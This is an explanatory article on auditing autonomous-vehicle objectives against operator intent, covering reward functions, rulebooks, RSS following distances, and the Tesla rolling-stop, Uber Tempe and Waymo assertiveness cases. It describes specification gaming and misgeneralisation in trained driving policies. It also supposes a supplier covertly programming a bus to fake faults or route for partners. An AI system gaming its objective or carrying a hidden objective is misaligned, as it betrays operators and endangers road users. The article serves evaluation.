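# Checking whether autonomous vehicles and transport optimisers pursue what their operators intend

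## Whose intent a vehicle should follow, and where its objective is found

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions such as a particular city or kind of road. The technology is in daily commercial use. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the distance driven at more than 200 million miles.

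An autonomous vehicle's software is built around an objective. This may be a formula that engineers wrote to score each manoeuvre, or a large body of recorded driving that they trained the software to resemble, and it is often both. Programs that route, price and schedule whole fleets also have objectives. These objectives may not match what the person or company running the vehicle wants. Anyone checking this needs to know whose wishes count and which file, data set or contract to look in.

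### One short drive in numbers

Suppose a car has to cover 60 metres of a side street to a drop-off point, and a pedestrian steps into the road halfway. Once a second, the software takes in the scene and sets the steering and speed. The policy is the rule that turns the scene into an action, and today it is often a neural network. The trajectory is the sequence of positions and actions from start to finish. A reward function scores each step. It might give 1 point for every 10 metres gained and subtract half a point per second, 2 points for a hard brake and 100 for hitting anyone. The return is the sum of these scores over the whole drive.

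If the car slows early and arrives after ten seconds, the return is 6 − 5 = 1. If it holds its speed, brakes hard and arrives after eight seconds, the return is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, so the gentle drive ranks higher. Whoever picked the numbers also decided, perhaps without noticing, that avoiding one hard brake is worth four seconds of a passenger's time.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return of a trajectory τ as G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where R is the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching the next state. Training raises the expected return, which is the average over many drives. If a gentle drive returns 1 and a drive with late braking returns 0, a policy that drives gently nine times in ten and brakes late the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9. Planning and control engineers usually flip the sign and minimise the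 result, which they call cost.

### Where the objective sits

In the older, modular design, separate programs perceive the scene, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and control the vehicle. A typical planner compares candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. Engineers write the cost terms and their weights by hand, so a checker with access to the code can read them. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the terms of published reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and warn that the weaknesses they found also apply to the objective functions of modular planners.

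That gets harder with end-to-end designs, in which a single trainable model turns sensor data into driving actions. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the rise of these designs in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. Training usually begins with imitation. The network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the average difference between its paths and the expert driver's. That average does not measure safety or comfort. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can be equally far from the expert's while one is smooth and the other full of needless braking. The objective is whatever the recorded drivers were trying to do, along with their bad habits, and the closest thing to a document stating it is the list of drives in the data set.

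Developers therefore add a second stage. In reinforcement learning the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that bring more reward. Imitation reflects driving quality only indirectly, as *SimWAM* (2026) puts the contrast, whereas reinforcement learning optimises the task reward itself. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a system for a driving challenge, gives its reward per step as

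rₜ = RCₜ × LDₜ − Corₜ − Tₜ

RC stands for route completion and LD for sideways alignment, both between 0 and 1. Cor and T are deductions; T equals 1 when the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, and the run then ends. Because RC and LD are multiplied, a car with an RC of 1 and an LD of 0.5 earns only 0.5 before deductions. T can cancel the reward from at most one perfect step, so most of the deterrent must come from the rewards the car misses after the run ends. A checker who has this one-line formula can work all this out in minutes.

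Hand-set weights have moved from the planner into training. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses four to balance driving style against safety. Yang and colleagues complain that researchers mostly tune such weights by hand and do not always report the rules for combining terms.

Developers use human judgement for qualities of driving that are hard to express as a formula. In one method, people watch two short clips and pick the better driving, and a model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that clip A is preferred to clip B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the clips' scores, so a clip that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) used a version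 of this method with two-second clips, which can show sudden braking but are unlikely to show that a car is blocking a junction.

People also disagree about which path is better. In the *DriveCritic* (2025) test pairs, people chose the human driver's path in 608 of 663 cases (about 92%) when the two paths traded lane-keeping against progress. When the paths differed only in progress, they chose it in 304 of 503 (about 60%), a split that a learned score turns into a single ranking.

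Raters can instead follow a marking scheme. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters for Waymo grade five-second paths through rare situations. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters may deduct more where faults combine. A path with one safety fault therefore scores 8, and a path with one needless brake and one pointless lane change scores at most 8. This weighting is a value judgement made by someone at Waymo.

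Several outside teams submitted models for scoring on this scale. Poutine, which used the rating score as its training reward, scored 7.986, the highest of the entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, scored 7.556, lower than an entry trained without reinforcement learning. The teams also used different training data, so the choice of reward cannot fully explain the scores.

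Commercial systems combine these sources. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that learns by reinforcement in a Simulator, a Critic that judges the driving, and a separate on-board layer that verifies each path before the car follows it. According to a later Waymo post, the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law and how comfortable the braking feels. Neither post gives the rewards or their weights. A checker would have to ask for the training data, the reward, the Critic's criteria and the limits in the on-board layer, since any of them can determine what the car does.

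### The parties and their interests

The operator is the person or organisation that uses the vehicle or planning system and is responsible for it. The operator may also be the owner, whose property wears out, or the manufacturer, which builds the vehicle and often writes or trains the software. The passenger wants to get somewhere. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are affected by the vehicle without having agreed to it, and the regulator sets limits largely on their behalf. Knox and colleagues add partner businesses, residents and research funders, and argue that the weight each party deserves differs between vehicles, and even between regions for the same vehicle. They suggest that there would ideally be many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

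These interests often conflict in small ways. For example, a passenger may ask to get out at a door beside a cycle lane while the next booking is already waiting. The workable rule is for the vehicle to follow the operator's intent, within the law, because the operator deployed it and can change its instructions or withdraw it. Passengers' wishes count as far as the operator has agreed to serve them, and other road users' interests set limits that the operator may not trade away.

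The operator may want something bad. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that an AI system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether a system follows its operator's intent and whether its behaviour is acceptable to everyone else.

How hard the first check is depends on who holds the software. A robotaxi company that develops its own ADS and owns and operates its fleet sets the objective itself and can inspect everything, while outsiders depend on what it publishes. The risk is that the company is assessing its own work. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver would be "grading its own homework", but it also says that the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying model, so a weakness in that model could appear in both the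 Driver and the Critic.

A private owner whose car runs on the manufacturer's software is in a much weaker position. She picks the destination and perhaps a driving style, while the manufacturer decides the rest and can change it overnight. The manufacturer's interests (fewer complaints, more sales, useful data) only partly overlap with hers. Her legal responsibility for a crash depends on the jurisdiction. She can rarely inspect a reward function, so she must rely on the manual, the update notes and the car's behaviour.

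A transit operator that buys automated buses from a supplier has some leverage through its contract. It can write its requirements into the tender and demand test results, logs and notice of software changes, but only if it does so before signing. The operator faces what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. Rudner and Toner draw this comparison for machine learning, so the problem applies to the operator's relationship with the software as well as with the supplier.

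### Intent, and three kinds of objective

The operator's intent is what the operator wants the system to achieve and avoid, including whatever nobody wrote down. The stated objective is the aim given in documents, settings, company statements or the system's own explanations. The implemented objective is the reward, cost function or set of rules that developers used to train or run the system. The revealed objective is the one that best explains the system's choices, given what it could perceive and do.

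A transit operator might want an automated shuttle bus to run on time without stranding people at the stop. The contract requires departures within two minutes of the timetable, and the supplier's cost function adds a penalty point for every minute of delay. The bus could then close its doors on time in front of a man with a walking frame. The operator would be right to complain, even though the cost function fits the contract well enough.

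Rudner and Toner use a similar scheme of ideal, design and revealed specification. Their ideal specification is what the designer wants, but a company other than the operator designed the shuttle, so the shuttle has to be judged against the operator's intent. Their revealed specification is the behaviour that people observe, whereas a revealed objective is inferred from that behaviour and can be mistaken.

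### Four ways they come apart

The shuttle's trouble began with its written objective. Designers have to optimise a measurable proxy for what they want, and the proxy leaves things out. Abouelazm and colleagues found reward functions that penalise any departure from a fixed target speed, typically the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather, so they penalise a car for slowing down in fog.

Training can itself create a gap between what operators intend and what a vehicle does. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which a planner received extra training on a reward for its planned trajectory. Of the variants compared, this one scored highest in open-loop testing, which compares a plan with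 a recording, but had the lowest success rate in closed-loop testing, where the car's actions change what happens next. Its speed offset was 0.64 metres per second after imitation and 0.70 after the extra training. With a reward that let the car's motion follow from its plan, the offset was −0.07.

A policy may also misgeneralise, meaning it learned something that only coincided with the objective during training. For example, if the car ahead always moved off correctly in the training scenes, a policy that learned to follow the car ahead would have scored perfectly there, but it would fail behind a driver who runs a red light.

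Software changes can also alter which drive the system prefers. In the side-street example, if riders complain about slow trips and a new release cuts the penalty for a hard brake from 2 points to 0.5, the late-braking drive returns 1.5 while the gentle one still returns 1. The ranking flips even though nobody changed the collision term. New training data or a retrained critic could have the same effect without any visible edit to the reward. Drift occurs when the gap between the operator's intent and the objective the system acts on keeps growing.

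Last, someone may deliberately design the implemented objective to serve another party. A supplier could program a bus to report a fault after an independent workshop services it, or a mapping partner could route a taxi past certain shops. Tests against the supplier's own specification will not expose such a feature if the specification includes it.

### Failures that look like a wrong objective

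Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. This behaviour could in principle have at least three causes. The perception software may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals. The system may have recognised them but been unable to stop in time. Or it may have recognised them and been able to stop, but continued because its objective penalised delay more than passing the bus illegally. The objective is wrong only in the third case, but the behaviour would look the same to a bystander in all three.

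Lack of skill is especially easy to mistake for intent because it can be so consistent. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning cannot improve behaviour that never appears among the policy's attempts. A car that never tried giving way in training will never give way on the road, however large the reward for it, and will look as if it was designed to force its way through.

Waymo says its model keeps an explicit list of objects and their attributes alongside its learned internal signals, so an investigator with access to the vehicle's internal records could check whether the bus was on the list. A pure end-to-end network may have no such list. In many of these networks, developers also train perception and planning together under a shared objective, so a poorly chosen reward can affect what the network detects.

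An investigator who has the implemented reward function can also use it to score the recorded drive and the drive that should have happened. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, the reward ranked this pair correctly, and the investigator can look for a fault in perception, skill or generalisation instead. The fix depends on the cause, since more training images of school buses won't help a car whose reward function penalises waiting for a stopped bus more than passing it illegally.

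## Stating the operator's intent as rules, limits and trade-offs

To compare a bad drive with the drive that should have happened, someone must first decide what should have happened. Operators rarely write this down in a form that a vehicle can be tested against. For example, "Run on time and look after the passengers" fairly summarises what a transit operator wants from its shuttle bus, but it doesn't define a failure that a test could detect.

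The operator can start by listing the outcomes it cares about, whose interests each one protects, and how to measure it. It then decides which outcomes are limits the bus must always respect and which ones the bus may trade against each other. For the shuttle, the list might begin like this.

| Outcome | Whose interest | Measurement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus hits nobody | Everyone on or near the road | Contacts, and speed at contact | Limit |
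| The bus stops fully at stop signs | Other road users, regulator | Lowest speed before the line | Limit |
| Nobody is left behind while boarding | Passengers | People within 10 metres walking to the door as it closes | Limit, for up to 60 seconds |
| The bus leaves on time | Operator, passengers further along | Seconds late | May be traded |
| Braking is gentle | Standing passengers | Hardest braking on the trip | May be traded, up to a cap |

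The second column shows who would be worse off if a line were relaxed. If the supplier proposes softer rules at stop signs to improve punctuality, the operator would gain and pedestrians would bear the risk. The boarding rule also makes the case of the man with the walking frame testable. A volunteer sets off towards the door from eight metres away at departure time, and the bus passes the test only if it waits in all twenty trials.

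How engineers measure a rule violation can change which of two cars looks better. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and advise engineers to think hardest about what the car should do when it has to break a rule. They use a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. Suppose one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 80 km/h for four. A rule that only records whether a car broke the limit scores them equally. Counting the seconds above the limit makes the faster car look better, by 4 to 10. Multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed, an alternative they offer, makes the slower car look better, by 50 to 140.

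### Weighted sums and ranked rules

Outcomes conflict, so the specification also needs a way to settle conflicts, usually a weighted sum. Suppose a van has stopped in a car's lane. The car will pass 0.4 metres from the van if it stays in its lane, or the full metre its designers wanted if it crosses the centre line. With a penalty of 10 points per metre of missing clearance and 5 points for crossing the line, staying incurs 6 points and crossing incurs 5, so the car crosses. If the van were parked closer to the kerb and left 0.6 metres, staying would incur 4 points and the car would keep to its lane, so these weights seem to produce sensible driving.

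In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Suppose the designers also deduct 0.05 points per second of delay and 500 points for hitting a person. A 1% chance of hitting someone then lowers the expected score by 5 points, the same as a wait of 100 seconds, so the car would take that chance to avoid any longer wait. Numerical tests can expose such trade-offs in a finished reward function, but an operator can rule them out beforehand by ranking the outcomes.

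Censi and colleagues call a ranked set of rules a rulebook. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares its candidate paths on the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Saving time then can't make up for a worse score on a higher-ranked collision rule. Rules can still be combined in a weighted sum, but only if they have equal rank.

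The planner of a Renault Zoe research car was tested with two rankings of its rules for passing a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When the two rules were swapped, the path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. A checker can predict both results from the ranked list alone, which is hard to do with a dozen interacting weights.

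Another of their experiments shows why it matters whose interest a rule protects. They gave the planner false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that somebody else caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. That priority protects the operator from liability at the expense of the people in both vehicles. An operator might defend this trade-off, but should make it knowingly.

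Strict ranking lets a trivial gain on a high rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the car will cross the line to improve its clearance from 0.99 metres to 1 metre. If the top rule were to minimise the chance of a collision, the car might never leave the depot. Designers deal with this problem by setting thresholds below which a violation counts as zero, so a checker has to examine the thresholds as closely as the order of the rules.

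A rulebook can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because developers can then settle details that nobody else cares about. When an operator buys from a supplier, though, the supplier decides whatever the contract leaves open. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate. Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

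### Rules about the order of events

Many traffic rules concern what must happen before what, and a score for a single moment cannot express them. Temporal logic can. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as G, "at every moment", and U, "until". A rule for stop signs might read

G (arrives → (¬enters U stopped))

One rule is that a car arriving at a stop sign must not enter the junction until it has stopped. A short program can check the log of every drive against this rule. If the logged speeds on the way to the line are 3.1, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.4 m/s, the car has failed, because it entered without stopping. Someone still has to define "stopped", for example as any speed below 0.1 m/s, since a sensor may never read exactly zero.

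The verdict is either yes or no, so a car that creeps past the stop sign at walking pace fails in the same way as one that ignores it at 30 mph. Censi and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car often cannot satisfy all its rules at once. A specification that only requires the car to satisfy every rule gives no guidance when it has to cross a solid line to avoid a crash. They therefore let engineers write individual rules in temporal logic and use a ranking of the rules to settle conflicts.

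### A limit that overrides the planner

Rules and weights shape what the planner chooses. An operator may also want a separate layer that enforces limits regardless of that choice. The best-known proposal for such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

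The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee afterwards, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A negative result counts as zero.

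If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, slightly more than the two-second gap driving instructors recommend. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, once the gap falls below the minimum, the vehicle brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

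The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 62.6 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 m |
| Rear car guarantees braking of 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 34.8 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 48.2 m |
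| Front car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

A supplier that wants a more assertive car can therefore nearly halve the gap by claiming better brakes, without changing the formula. If the claim is false on a wet road, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² from a gap of 23.9 metres, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s, or 28 mph.

Excessive caution also causes problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if drivers had to assume the car in front could stop instantly, they would have to treat it as already stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set values such as the front car's maximum braking, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

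### What a proof covers

A limit like this is attractive because it allows a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that test driving cannot replace such a proof. To show that a car causes less than one death per billion hours, a developer would need to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning code.

The proof for the following distance works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and the cars cannot collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. If it does, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and the formula guarantees enough room for it to stop or regain a safe gap. It is then in a safe position again, and the argument repeats.

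This shows that a car that follows the rule will not run into the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. The proof also assumes that the rear car measures the gap and speeds correctly, reacts within ρ and can brake at b. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, with a statistical argument instead of a proof about driving. RSS is meant to keep the car from causing an accident, but the car can still be in one. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour who swerves into it.

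The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Suppose a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a car at 16 m/s that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and ignore the response time. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, yet the rear car gets 2 metres closer before the speeds match. Since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that robotic cars may use a higher value of b than human drivers, a checker should confirm that the values in use satisfy this condition.

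Proofs on paper can also contain mistakes. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error that Thusitha Parakrama of the parts company Mobis had found in the original derivation of this formula. Software that checks each step of a proof reduces this risk. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports such a check for RSS with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, but only for motion along the lane, not lane changes. Its method also produces monitors that compare a simulated car with the mathematical model and flag any moment when they differ. This helps to check whether the real vehicle behaves like the car in the equations, which the proof does not establish.

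Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into concrete conditions that someone can check than as a method of driving. That is a fair account of its value to an operator. But the conditions still have to be the right ones, and a company can write precise conditions for something it should not do at all.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to cars in the test programme for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. The update allowed a car to roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for this:

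- the driver had enabled the function in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The specification was quite careful, and whoever wrote it had evidently considered when a rolling stop is least dangerous. But the function appeared to break state laws that require a full stop, as a Reuters report in Insurance Journal noted. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and agreed on 20 January to disable the function, fifteen months after releasing it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and the recall form lists the share with the defect as 100%, as expected when the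 defect is part of the design.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issues because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. NHTSA replied that the law prohibits selling vehicles with unsafe defects, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Many human drivers do the same thing at empty junctions, and Musk's argument has some force if the car's view is clear. But the conditions about other road users depend on what the car has detected. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the condition that no cyclist had been detected would still be met. A full stop protects that cyclist by giving everyone at the junction more time.

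A car that rolled through a stop sign at 5 mph with all seven conditions met would have passed any test against Tesla's own specification. It would have failed the temporal-logic rule for stop signs on its first drive, because that rule comes from traffic law rather than the manufacturer's design. An operator therefore needs a list of legal limits from a source other than the supplier, and should test every release against it. Drivers had to opt in to the mode, which Tesla called "Assertive", but their consent does not remove this need, because the people crossing the road had not consented.

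### False alarms and braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail how the software made its decisions.

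Uber's engineers had worried that the system might brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They therefore defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the human, while it checked the hazard and gave the human a chance to take over. If the danger persisted, the car braked up to those limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if harder braking would have made the collision less severe.

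The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. The designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and their human operators had reported meeting such people. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but suppressed braking for one second. The car sounded its alert with 0.2 seconds left and hit her at 39 mph.

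The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the rules affected the impact. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from that instant would have cut the impact speed to around 17 mph and the impact energy to less than a fifth. Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved little, because under the cap of 5 m/s³ the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, longer than the time left, and the car would still have hit at around 30 to 35 mph. A reviewer who looked at each setting separately could easily have missed their combined effect.

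In effect, Uber had ranked avoiding needless hard braking above reducing harm in a collision the car could no longer avoid. Censi and colleagues suggest the opposite, with a top-level rule that scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps slowing down even when it cannot stop in time. Uber's concern had some basis. In the eighteen months before the crash, its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended them, though the NTSB does not say that hard braking was the cause.

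The engineers accepted this trade-off because they were relying on the human operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

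After the crash, Uber dropped the one-second suppression, allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. It also fixed the tracking and made the software account for pedestrians who cross mid-block. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. The perception failures and the braking choice were separate faults, and each was worth fixing on its own.

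### Making cars more assertive on purpose

Companies can also shift these trade-offs openly. Waymo's robotaxis had been known for giving way to everybody, but in December 2025 the company confirmed that it had been making them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Wall Street Journal). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand the service in busy San Francisco.

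Ludwick's example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a human would. In a rulebook, this would mean ranking the rule against obstruction above the rule about the line, at least when the other lane is clear. That ranking is easy to defend, and it benefits other drivers as well as Waymo. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the same general argument years earlier when they required that RSS not produce overly defensive driving, which confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

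Other behaviour that Bindley describes is harder to justify in this way. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. Another changed lanes without signalling, and a man on a crosswalk saw one accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, although Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop fully. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) states that Waymo confirmed such observations, but according to Bindley, Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. In an interview for WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymo denied intending its cars to bend the rules. The U-turn could therefore be a side effect of the new style or the result of an unrelated error, such as misreading a sign.

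Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that the change undermines safety, the main argument for these cars. Waymo would presumably cite its figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. But that figure covers five cities and 100 million miles, many of them presumably driven in the old style, so it is weak evidence about the new one. Comparing near misses and traffic violations on the same streets before and after the change would give much better evidence.

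*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, helps to explain why people disagree about this. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts, so a company that measures how often its cars give way still cannot work out from its own data how often they should.

Tesla has left more of the choice to the driver. In October 2025 it added a speed profile called "Mad Max" to FSD, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The name dates from a 2018 Tesla experiment, and a slow profile called "Sloth" came with it, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny as US regulators probe aggressive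 driving*. Tesla promoted the faster profile for drivers who are running late, as EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reported. This convenience benefits only the people in the car.

When Tesla released the profile, NHTSA had just opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those crashes came before the profile, so they are not evidence about it. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile and repeated that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying the law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classed the profile as a hazard because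 there were no reports of actual harm.

Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of cars in this mode driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. It concludes that the software must be breaking the law deliberately, because Tesla's cameras can read the signs. This is plausible for the speeding, since the mode exists to go faster, but less so for the stop signs, which the cars may have missed, as Waymo's may have missed the school buses.

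An operator should also check whether a new profile removes existing controls. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025) records an owner's October 2025 complaint to NHTSA that the new version of FSD no longer let drivers in the Standard profile set a maximum margin over the speed limit, such as 10% or 15%, and that the car often sped on highways as a result. Nobody appears to have verified the complaint. If it is accurate, Tesla replaced the owner's limit with its own trade-off, while the owner remained responsible for the speed.

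## Checking a reward function before training

An operator's limits and trade-offs affect a trained car only if the reward function reflects them. A checker can test this on paper before training begins. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research code, so the results are evidence about research practice at the time, not about cars now on the road.

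The checker needs the reward formula, the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step, and the discount factor, which is the number training multiplies a reward by for each step it lies in the future. Most of the work is then imagining a few drives and adding up the rewards for each. Three drives are enough to start with: one where the car completes its trip, one where it drives well but crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space.

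| Check | What the checker does | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Looks for reward for driving habits rather than results, and for an argument that it does no harm | A flaw |
| 2. Ranking | Scores two drives that everyone would rank the same way | A flaw |
| 3. Risk | Works out the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | A flaw |
| 4. Loopholes | Scores a drive with a bad habit against the same drive without it | A flaw |
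| 5. Missing outcomes | Compares the terms with the list of outcomes that matter | A warning |
| 6. Double counting | Looks for two terms that measure the same outcome | A warning |
| 7. Tuning | Finds out how the developers chose the numbers | A warning |
| 8. Gaps in the description | Confirms that the formula, end conditions, discount factor and time step are all on paper | A warning |

A warning needs a closer look but may turn out to be harmless. For example, a function with no comfort term might suit a delivery van that carries only parcels. But a function that scores a crash above staying parked is wrong whatever the vehicle is used for.

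### Reward for good habits

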